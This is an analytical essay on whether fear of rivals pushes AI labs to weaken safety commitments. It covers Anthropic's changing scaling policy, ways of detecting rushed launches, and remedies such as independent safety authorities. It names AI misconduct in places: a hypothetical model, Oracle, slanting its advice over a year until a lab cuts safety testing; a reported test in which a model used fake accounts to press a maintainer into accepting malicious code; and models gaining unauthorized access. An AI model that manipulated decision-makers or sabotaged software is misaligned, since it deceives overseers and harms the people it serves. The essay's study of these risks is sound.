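Competitors would almost certainly carry on without Anthropic. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, Anthropic's departure would delay the most advanced AI by months at most.

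It is less clear that the companies likely to lead if Anthropic stopped are more careless. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside ranking, gave failing grades only to xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. OpenAI and Google, which are better placed to lead than those three, both passed, and the reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment.

Anthropic (2026) credits its safety framework with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and with helping to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Rivals might have paid less attention to Anthropic if it had been well behind them, but they can just as easily copy a weakened framework.

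There is much less evidence that this influence outweighs what Anthropic adds to the race. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from the latter in September 2026. He said both companies were more focused on beating each other and global competitors than on safety, according to Fortune (2026). Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who had left Anthropic in February, wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Both men had first-hand knowledge of the company, but two departures can't settle the question.

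Any lab that considers itself the most careful can make the same argument. If several do, each lab's continued development becomes part of the others' reason not to pause.

### The promise of September 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), and it described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined.

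Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if the safeguards for the next level were not ready in time, but a footnote qualified this commitment from the start. Williams and Freund trace how the exception grew in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

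Anthropic had a competitor clause six months before OpenAI adopted one. Its published list of that version's most notable changes left out the broader exception, and many people still believed that the pause commitment was unconditional.

The promise did lead Anthropic to activate ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards even when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

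### What version 3.0 removed

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, without the pause commitment. The Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum over military use the same day, but Anthropic's published reasons for the new policy don't mention that dispute. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. It cut back on future ones by no longer specifying higher safety levels in advance or promising security strong enough to keep a foreign state from stealing a model.

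Anthropic also replaced a threshold that it was close to reaching. Under the old policy, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic would have required an "affirmative case", a document explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. In a February 10 entry in its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but wrote that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) changed the threshold to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one and dropped the requirement for an affirmative case.

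The timing looks bad, although Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5. It also acknowledged that it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table follows the wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026).

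| What models can do | What Anthropic plans regardless of rivals | What it recommends for the whole industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
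| Sabotage important work, for example inside an AI company | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in its reports | A strong argument that the models will not do so |
| Automate AI research | Pursue security research, log and analyze all critical development work, test alignment and publish reports | A strong argument covering hostile states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

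Anthropic promises safeguards against known weapons, but for models that could sabotage their makers or automate research, it mostly promises to report, test and do research. Its recommendations to the industry are stricter for these models, so the gap between what it promises and what it recommends is widest where it thinks the danger is greatest.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals on which Anthropic grades itself. Anthropic says these are not "hard commitments". One goal is to be better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug bounty program combined. By April it had met two goals, including one to launch ambitious security research projects. Launching a project is much easier than finishing one, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

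Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on its models, including some it uses only internally. The company must explain why the benefits justify the risks, and admit when a model is dangerous even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy approve each report. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rivals already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve it. OpenAI requires no such approval for the equivalent decision.

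Anthropic must get outside review of a report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version withholds important information, or if the Trust asks for a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They see a nearly complete report and have 30 days to publish their comments, but they can't block a release.

### The competitor clause, condition by condition

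Appendix A of the policy lists three situations in which rivals' conduct creates a duty for Anthropic.

The most demanding duty applies when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival's progress can end it before the model is safe.

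Anthropic must also delay if it has "strong evidence" that every company that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument. It must then match or exceed their overall level of protection before going ahead. This duty does not apply if even one of those companies is careless or secretive. If there were four such competitors, each with an independent 80 percent chance of proving that it was careful, the chance that all four would do so would be about 41 percent (0.8⁴).

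The remaining duty is weaker but easier to trigger. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic must make a "significant effort" to match it, but does not have to delay anything in the meantime.

None of this requires a delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic says it fears. The clause also differs from OpenAI's in what happens when the company is unsure about its rivals. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model before lowering its safeguards, so they stay in place if it is unsure. Anthropic has to delay only if it is confident about its rivals, so it may proceed when it is unsure, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

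### What versions 3.1 to 3.4 changed

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026 and did not restore the pause commitment. In version 3.1, of April 2, it made explicit that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, which it said had always been true. The revision did not oblige it to pause.

Version 3.2 (April 29) gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. This was probably the most useful change, because it lets someone other than management request a review.

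On May 26, in version 3.3, Anthropic redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model previously met the threshold if it could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team. Now it must be able to replace a kind of specialist of whom only hundreds exist. But the new definition also covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, while the old one required far greater damage.

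In version 3.4, of July 8, Anthropic narrowed the threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if overall progress has doubled in speed and AI is plausibly the reason. If more computing and better methods normally multiply a lab's effective computing power by 9 each year, doubling the speed means multiplying it by 81 (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic specified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI was making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall rate was steady or falling. This has some logic, since the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. But the threshold also defines a "highly capable" model, so narrowing it could postpone both automatic outside review and the two duties to delay in Appendix A.

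Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who must receive a completely unredacted Risk Report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main reason for version 3.0 was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. It argued that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

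Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards Anthropic might need later were beyond any single company. The research organization RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

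These are good reasons to think the old policy was badly designed, but they do not explain why Anthropic should continue when it can't meet its own standard. A company with no competitors could simply wait if a test was ambiguous or a safeguard was impossible, so only the argument about rivals is a reason to continue.

Anthropic was acting on a forecast, and it conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Gemini 3 had prompted OpenAI's code red, but no single launch or discovery by a rival prompted Anthropic's change. The first evidence went against the forecast, because six months later OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, chose to halt some training. The halt was short, and OpenAI emerged from it with a stronger model, so the forecast may still prove correct.

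### Whether the promise ever constrained anything

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. The exception would have given the company a reason to play down the risk its models added. Dropping the promise openly seemed best to them, and they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

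They still saw drawbacks. A broken promise would have attracted public attention and perhaps regulators, whereas a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits a high risk and justifies going ahead will not. Other companies may weaken their frameworks without adding comparable reports. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They wrote that if the problem is that companies can't act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

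Other critics were harsher. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" and that its efforts to prevent harm had always fallen short. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warned of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development and so encourage companies to loosen them further.

The ASL-3 safeguards are evidence that the pause commitment constrained Anthropic, even though it gave way under competitive pressure. Anthropic built the safeguards to comply with the policy and applied them in doubtful cases. But it also said that they came at a reasonable cost, so the company kept the commitment while the burden was manageable and withdrew it before the burden could become heavy. An Anthropic board member defended the change as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The comparison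 weakens that defense, because Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't act on a temptation he expected to feel.

### The August position

On August 14, 2026, four days before OpenAI disclosed its two-week halt, Anthropic said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Its models had also gained unauthorized access during tests that summer, after someone mistakenly gave them internet access, according to Axios.

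The position was defensible because a lab can correct a mistake like that without stopping its training. But it depended on staff following the safeguards, and here they had failed to apply a basic one. Anthropic also had no rule like the one that restricted Astra, because its thresholds cover weapons, sabotage and automated research but not cyberattacks. Version 3.0 had dropped an earlier reference to cyber operations.

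Anthropic later paused some training too, as Nolan reported. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that "we must slow the pace". He wrote that he had always tried to put caution ahead of speed but now thought more was necessary.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accused the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

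The company's shares began trading the next day. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the sale raised more than $81 billion, a record, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. They counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and several Fields Medal-winning mathematicians. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute behind the safety index, signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The organizers accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

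The variety of signers shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence about how safe the company is. Verdon and Tegmark, for example, are unlikely to agree on whether a lab should ever pause. The signers objected that only Anthropic markets itself as the safe lab. They did not claim that it was more dangerous than OpenAI or Google, which they also described as racing.

The claim that Anthropic had "quietly" weakened its pledges was right about the weakening. The word "quietly" is unfair to the February rewrite, which the company announced and explained at length, but it fits the broader exception of October 2024 much better.

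In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic had warned investors of "political backlash" over its views on safety, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Anthropic came closest to answering the charge of racing on November 30, in a second essay by Amodei. He denied that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" was a rush to beat careless developers to powerful AI. He wrote that the point was to prove by example that companies can act responsibly and to use market pressure to make the others follow, as reported by Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

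### A delay without a promise

Amodei also announced several delays in that essay. According to the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Johnson's headline instead describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers against misuse, and limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

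Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the pretraining delay. Nothing in Appendix A clearly required it either, so Anthropic voluntarily did roughly what it had once promised to do. A six-week delay would use up between 12 and 23 percent of a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese developers, and close to half of a three-month lead over an American developer. A company that can accept that loss voluntarily could probably have promised at least a short pause.

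He remained opposed to a general halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, agreed that the American lead is short but argued that the United States should therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He reasoned that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than any lead over China.

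Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this promise so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely powerful AI, so the waits would total 84 days.

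Amodei said he could extend the pretraining delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. If a rival pulls ahead before then, nothing in version 3.4 would prevent Anthropic from starting pretraining for that reason.

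## How fear-driven decisions could be detected inside a lab

If Anthropic cuts its pretraining delay short in January, outsiders will have trouble telling whether it finished the safety work early or feared a competitor. The company's own records could probably show which. Much of what outsiders know about hurried launches at Google and OpenAI comes from leaks, anonymous employees and the companies' own posts. But every lab has launch schedules, staff lists and computing budgets, which can show whether and when a decision departed from an earlier plan.

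Under Cold War pressure, the US Navy shortened and narrowed a planned overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion, dropping safety-critical work to get it back into service sooner. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recount the case in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from earlier disasters. The Scorpion was later lost with its crew. People still dispute why it sank, but the cuts to the overhaul are clear because the original plan can be compared with the work done.

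### Records of testing and staffing

The simplest measure is the number of days between the final version of a model and its release. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given its testers just days to evaluate models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that testers had days for o3, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that sources attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. The single week OpenAI had allowed for GPT-4o's riskiest tests is consistent with a trend toward shorter testing. The size of the drop is less certain, because "six months" may cover everything between training and launch, while "days" may be the time that one group of testers had.

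A lab therefore has to define when the testing period begins. Developers save many copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may keep adjusting it until launch. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists three possible starting points: the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint similar enough to the version the lab deploys. Counting from the first makes a lab look patient even if it barely tested the version it deployed, while counting from the last makes it look hasty even if it spent months testing a nearly identical version. annawang also suggests that the lab send an outside auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, which would establish the date and show later which version the lab had tested.

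A lab should record each waived or shortened test, with the date, the reason and the name of whoever approved it. According to the news site NeuronFeed, former OpenAI safety researcher Rosie Campbell testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. Comparing the deployment and evaluation dates would reveal a lapse like that, but not the reason for it. The records would also have to cover a lab's partners, since Microsoft made this release.

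Changes to the tests matter too. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. It then changed core assumptions in its risk model, and about two and a half years later losses tied to rising rates set off a run on the bank, which collapsed. Kroll and colleagues use the case as an example of a culture that rejects bad news. If a lab lowers a pass mark soon after a model fails, the log should show both events side by side.

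Staffing records are harder to interpret, because a headcount doesn't show whether a team's work has spread through the company or stopped. When OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, it moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports the company's explanation that it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research. Fortune (2024) later named eight more researchers who had left, including co-founder John Schulman. A better record would show how much time each person spent on safety before the move and six months afterward. Such a record could also show whether the temporary transfers in OpenAI's 2025 code red took anyone away from testing, which is still an open question.

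### The Superalignment computing pledge

OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI smarter than people. It publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to that share (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, and nobody has published the share it delivered.

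The team got its computing from a budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but the sources said leaders routinely refused. The team still published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The wording makes it hard to say how far OpenAI fell short. One source said the team never learned how the company meant to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI could have delivered almost nothing by May 2024 and still claimed to be on schedule. Disbanding the team makes that defense much weaker, unless OpenAI gave the computing power to the researchers who took over the work.

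The pledge also applied only to computing secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 400 units two years later, the promised 20 units would fall from 20 percent of its computing to 5 percent. A company could therefore keep the promise while safety research shrank as a share of its work. A useful pledge would specify the total, the amount due each quarter, and who counts as a recipient. The lab would then record the computing it promised, allocated and supplied, along with every request it refused.

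There is little sign that fear of a rival caused this shortfall. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when the board briefly fired Sam Altman and the team's co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, lost his influence for supporting the move. Another said the team had been short of computing from the beginning. Internal politics explains the worsening after November 2023 at least as well as competition does. Showing that a threat was responsible would require evidence that refusals increased after an alarm with a known date, or that managers gave a competitor as their reason.

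### Checking whether a drop is more than chance

Suppose a lab declares an emergency over a rival's new model. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Eight launches before the alarm | Three launches after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Days from final model to release | 34, 41, 38, 29, 45, 36, 40, 33 | 24, 19, 26 |
| Average | 37 | 23 |
| Planned tests finished before release | 97% | 78% |

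The earlier times have a standard deviation, a measure of their usual spread, of about 5 days. Two standard deviations below their average of 37 days is about 27 days, and the times for all three later launches were shorter than that.

With so few launches, it is safer to add a check that doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. If the alarm made no difference, any three of the eleven launches were equally likely to be the three shortest. There are 165 possible sets of three, so the chance that the three launches after the alarm would be the shortest is 1 in 165, or about 0.6 percent. After only one launch, the chance that it would be the shortest is 1 in 9, so that result could easily be luck. A lab that releases only a few major models a year might need most of a year to be confident.

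This reasoning fails if testing times were already falling. If the first eight had fallen steadily from 45 days to 29, the next three might have just continued the trend.

A real drop can also be harmless, because better tools may let a lab do the same tests in less time. That is unlikely here, since the lab finished 97 percent of its planned tests before the alarm and only 78 percent afterward (last row of the table). It would also help to look at products the rival didn't threaten. If testing for the lab's transcription software stayed near 37 days while testing for its chatbots fell to 23, better tools across the company would not explain the difference. The lab would still need to check its memos and meeting notes to find out whether the managers were afraid or had some other reason to hurry.

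### Scoring forecasts of rivals

A lab could ask for written estimates of each competitor's progress, like those American agencies made of Soviet missiles. Every quarter, several people would separately write down the probability that a named rival will release a model that beats a set score on a specific test by a given date. At least one of them should have nothing to gain from an early launch. The lab would date the forecasts, store them where nobody could edit them, and score them once the outcome was known.

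A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose a product chief gives each of ten possible breakthroughs by rivals an 80 percent chance, and three happen. The score is (3 × 0.2² + 7 × 0.8²) ÷ 10, or 0.46. A colleague who said 30 percent every time would score 0.21.

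The Brier score penalizes complacency as well as alarm, so the lab also has to look at the direction of the errors. The product chief expected eight breakthroughs and saw three. If 80 percent had been the right probability and the events were independent, the chance of seeing three or fewer would have been less than one in a thousand. One or two failed forecasts would prove little, because a threat with an 80 percent chance doesn't happen one time in five.

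Written forecasts could also reveal when someone is using a threat to win an argument, as DARPA's director did with Japan. If a manager privately forecasts a 20 percent chance that a rival will catch up, then calls it almost certain in a memo asking for a shorter test, the lab's problem is exaggeration rather than sincere alarm.

The same people should forecast what their own models will do, which OpenAI misjudged before the July 2026 break-ins. If a lab repeatedly overestimates its rivals and underestimates its own models, both errors encourage it to rush. Forecasts about rivals will be harder to score, though, because a competitor may keep its best model secret for months.

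### When an AI supplies the forecast

Executives may soon get their estimates of rivals from an AI system. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which this distorts a decision.

In the scenario, Cindy Chen runs a lab called Prometheus and takes strategic advice from its internal model, Oracle, which has an excellent record on subjects like supply chains. Over a year, Oracle gives her the impression that the company pays too much for safety, without saying so outright. When she asks for a market analysis, it adds evidence that labs with more safety measures have weaker market positions, but omits that looking at a longer period would have led to different conclusions. It keeps pointing out to the chief technology officer where safety rules have slowed engineers, and it encourages the chair of the board to think of an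 AI takeover as science fiction.

Oracle reports with "high confidence" that a rival, Titan, is within eight weeks of a breakthrough in using AI for AI research. It bases this on unusual purchases, academic hiring and a cryptic remark at a conference. Prometheus is at least twelve weeks from using its own system, mainly because of safety testing. Chen persuades the other executives and the board to cut the testing short, and Prometheus deploys early. Titan turns out to have been several months behind.

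Scoring Oracle's forecasts all together might have made this worse, because its very good average would have given Chen more reason to believe the false alarm. The lab would have to score Oracle's claims about rivals separately from its other predictions and check whether the errors tended to favor speed. The executives' agreement did not provide independent support, since all of them had been consulting Oracle. The launch records would show a sudden cut in testing but not the year of persuasion before it, so an investigator would need Oracle's saved conversations.

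Levy and his co-authors asked eight researchers to rate this scenario and four others. The median rating was "realistic" or "very realistic" for four of the five, but the researchers disagreed widely about which scenarios were riskiest, and eight opinions are thin evidence. Some evidence suggests that current models will try to manipulate people. During a British government test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts and emails to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and it was far cruder than a year of slanted advice. A model with no hidden aim could also cause a false alarm by overstating weak evidence.

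### What the safety frameworks promise

Labs have published few commitments that would help anyone detect these problems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, later revised) scored twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0 percent, for a practice the framework didn't mention, to 100 percent, for one that met the highest standard. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

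Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent and Cohere scored lowest, at 8. The median was 18 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audits, and all twelve scored zero for a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

The section on risk culture covers leaders' stated commitment, awareness of risk in daily work, and freedom to speak up. Eight developers scored 10 percent or less for awareness. The chipmaker NVIDIA led with 75 percent because it committed to safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger, which could reveal a rushed decision. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50 percent, Anthropic for regular training in information security and xAI for saying it might survey employees about future developments. On speaking up, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42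 scored 90 percent for measures such as anonymous reporting. OpenAI scored 25 percent because its framework includes a whistleblower policy but no promise against retaliation.

These scores measure companies' written frameworks, which the companies don't always follow. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results. They also disclose that their organization, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. They scored Anthropic before it removed the pause commitment.

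Comparing successive versions of a framework may be more useful for detection than the scores are. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give them certain documents. Google DeepMind similarly went from saying it would update its safety arguments to saying it might do so if necessary. After a change like that, a lab can skip the step without a waiver, so the number of waivers could fall because the rules had become weaker.

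A high score for culture would not guarantee much either. Kroll and colleagues warn that "culture is not an operating system" and can't be installed like a component. In their view, it grows out of an organization's history, incentives and distribution of power. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior employee to object to a launch, but the objection will succeed only if the organization has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one. They argue mostly from past accidents, where warnings are easier to recognize in hindsight, but Google's launch of Bard over its reviewers' objections fits their argument.

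The warning also applies to records, which can become "expensive but meaningless rituals", a phrase the paper borrows from the accounting scholar Michael Power. A log of waived tests is useful only if someone with the authority to act on it reads it.

### What the records would miss

Measures that count time from a model's release date don't work if the lab never releases the model. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have been debating whether to keep their most capable future models for internal use only, according to an Axios report summarized in Parekh's *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (2026). Internal models are already ahead of public ones. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used data from the evaluator METR to estimate that Anthropic's were ahead by an average of about five points on a capability index between late February and late September 2026.

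Internal use carries its own risks. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said in September that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Fear of a rival could make this worse, because a lab can use its newest model to speed up its own research long before it has a product to sell. Testing time should therefore also be measured up to the day when most employees can first use a model.

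The lab also controls nearly all the evidence. Outsiders can usually see the release date and the published safety report, but not the original schedule or the list of waived tests. Managers who know that someone is counting days can declare a model final sooner, or call a launch "experimental", as Google did with Bard and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Employees could fill some of the gaps, but they may be afraid to. Kahn's sources withheld their names because they feared losing their jobs, their company shares or both. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that allowed it to take back vested shares if they criticized the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing it. Legal protection for staff who report risks may help, but employees' silence is still weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

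Scores for a model's behavior cannot replace this evidence. A patient lab can release a model that behaves badly, since some faults are hard to find, and a frightened lab can skip half its tests and still happen to release one that behaves well. If a lab runs a skipped test after release and finds a serious fault, the result shows what the lab missed but not why its managers skipped the test.

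## What could counteract fear-driven decisions

A fear-driven release happens in steps. Managers come to believe that a rival is about to win, they waive or shorten their own tests, and nobody with the power to stop the launch does so. Competitors then see the launch and become more afraid. The proposed remedies interrupt different steps, and most experience with them comes from outside AI.

### A separate authority over safety rules

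On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organization as much as the foam.

NASA feared losing political support. Its space station was over budget, and the White House and Congress had in effect put the agency on probation. NASA had promised to launch a key section of the station by February 19, 2004, and headquarters gave managers a screen saver that counted down to that date. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit another shuttle's booster. Managers chose not to classify the strike as an anomaly that they had to resolve, and they let the study of its cause slip until after Columbia's launch. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers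 asked three times for pictures of the wing and never got them. They had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, a reversal of the usual requirement to prove it was safe.

The program's managers controlled the schedule, the budget and the waivers of technical requirements. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the standards, have the sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

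NASA set up such an authority in 2004 under its chief engineer. Michael Griffin, who became administrator the next year, later moved much of its power to the agency's field centers. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle launch because foam might still come off the tank. Griffin overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that a delay would leave less time between the remaining flights before the shuttle retired. The two officials did not appeal, and the shuttle landed safely in July.

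Shuttles had often lost foam and landed safely before Columbia's last flight, so this safe landing doesn't prove Griffin right. But this time the objections reached him in writing, and he had to explain in public why he overruled them.

In a frontier lab, the equivalent office would control the list of required tests and their pass marks. It would also decide whether the lab could call a launch "experimental", as Google did. A safety title would not be enough, since Google's head of AI governance suggested accepting lower fairness scores, so the office must also not be responsible for the launch date.

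Someone must still be able to overrule a safety panel's refusal, because a mistaken refusal can also do harm. At OpenAI, the chief executive has this power over the internal safety panel. An independent committee of the board would be better, provided it had to approve any waiver before the launch and give its reasons in writing. Stan (2026) reports a weaker version in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic aim to have such a committee meet by January 31, 2027, but only to review whether the company has kept its promises.

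The main objection is that a safety office will refuse too often, because people blame it for accidents and seldom for delays. The lab could at least check this later by going back to the written refusals and counting how many of the feared problems appeared.

### A second opinion on the threat

A safety office can do little about a false belief that a rival is about to win, because judging rivals is not its job. A lab could ask outsiders to check its estimate of the rival. The CIA tried this in 1976, and the outsiders' estimate was more alarming and less accurate than the CIA's.

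Critics of the CIA, including members of President Ford's intelligence advisory board, complained that it had been too relaxed about the Soviet Union. The complaint had some merit. American estimates had been too high during the missile gap, but they were then too low for the number of missiles the Soviets would build in the late 1960s. The CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to an experiment in which three panels of outsiders, together called Team B, saw the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts and wrote competing estimates. Two panels dealt with missile accuracy and air defense. Only the third, which dealt with Soviet aims and was led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became famous.

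Pipes's panel argued that the CIA counted weapons and neglected intentions, and that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to win a nuclear war. It expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. It also found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one without anybody noticing. The Air Force had similarly defended its count of Soviet missiles.

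The CIA's forecasts of Soviet modernization were also too high in these years, so Team B pushed in the wrong direction. Pipes later defended the panel by saying that its subject was Soviet thinking. That may be a fair defense of what it said about Soviet doctrine, but it doesn't justify its weapons forecasts.

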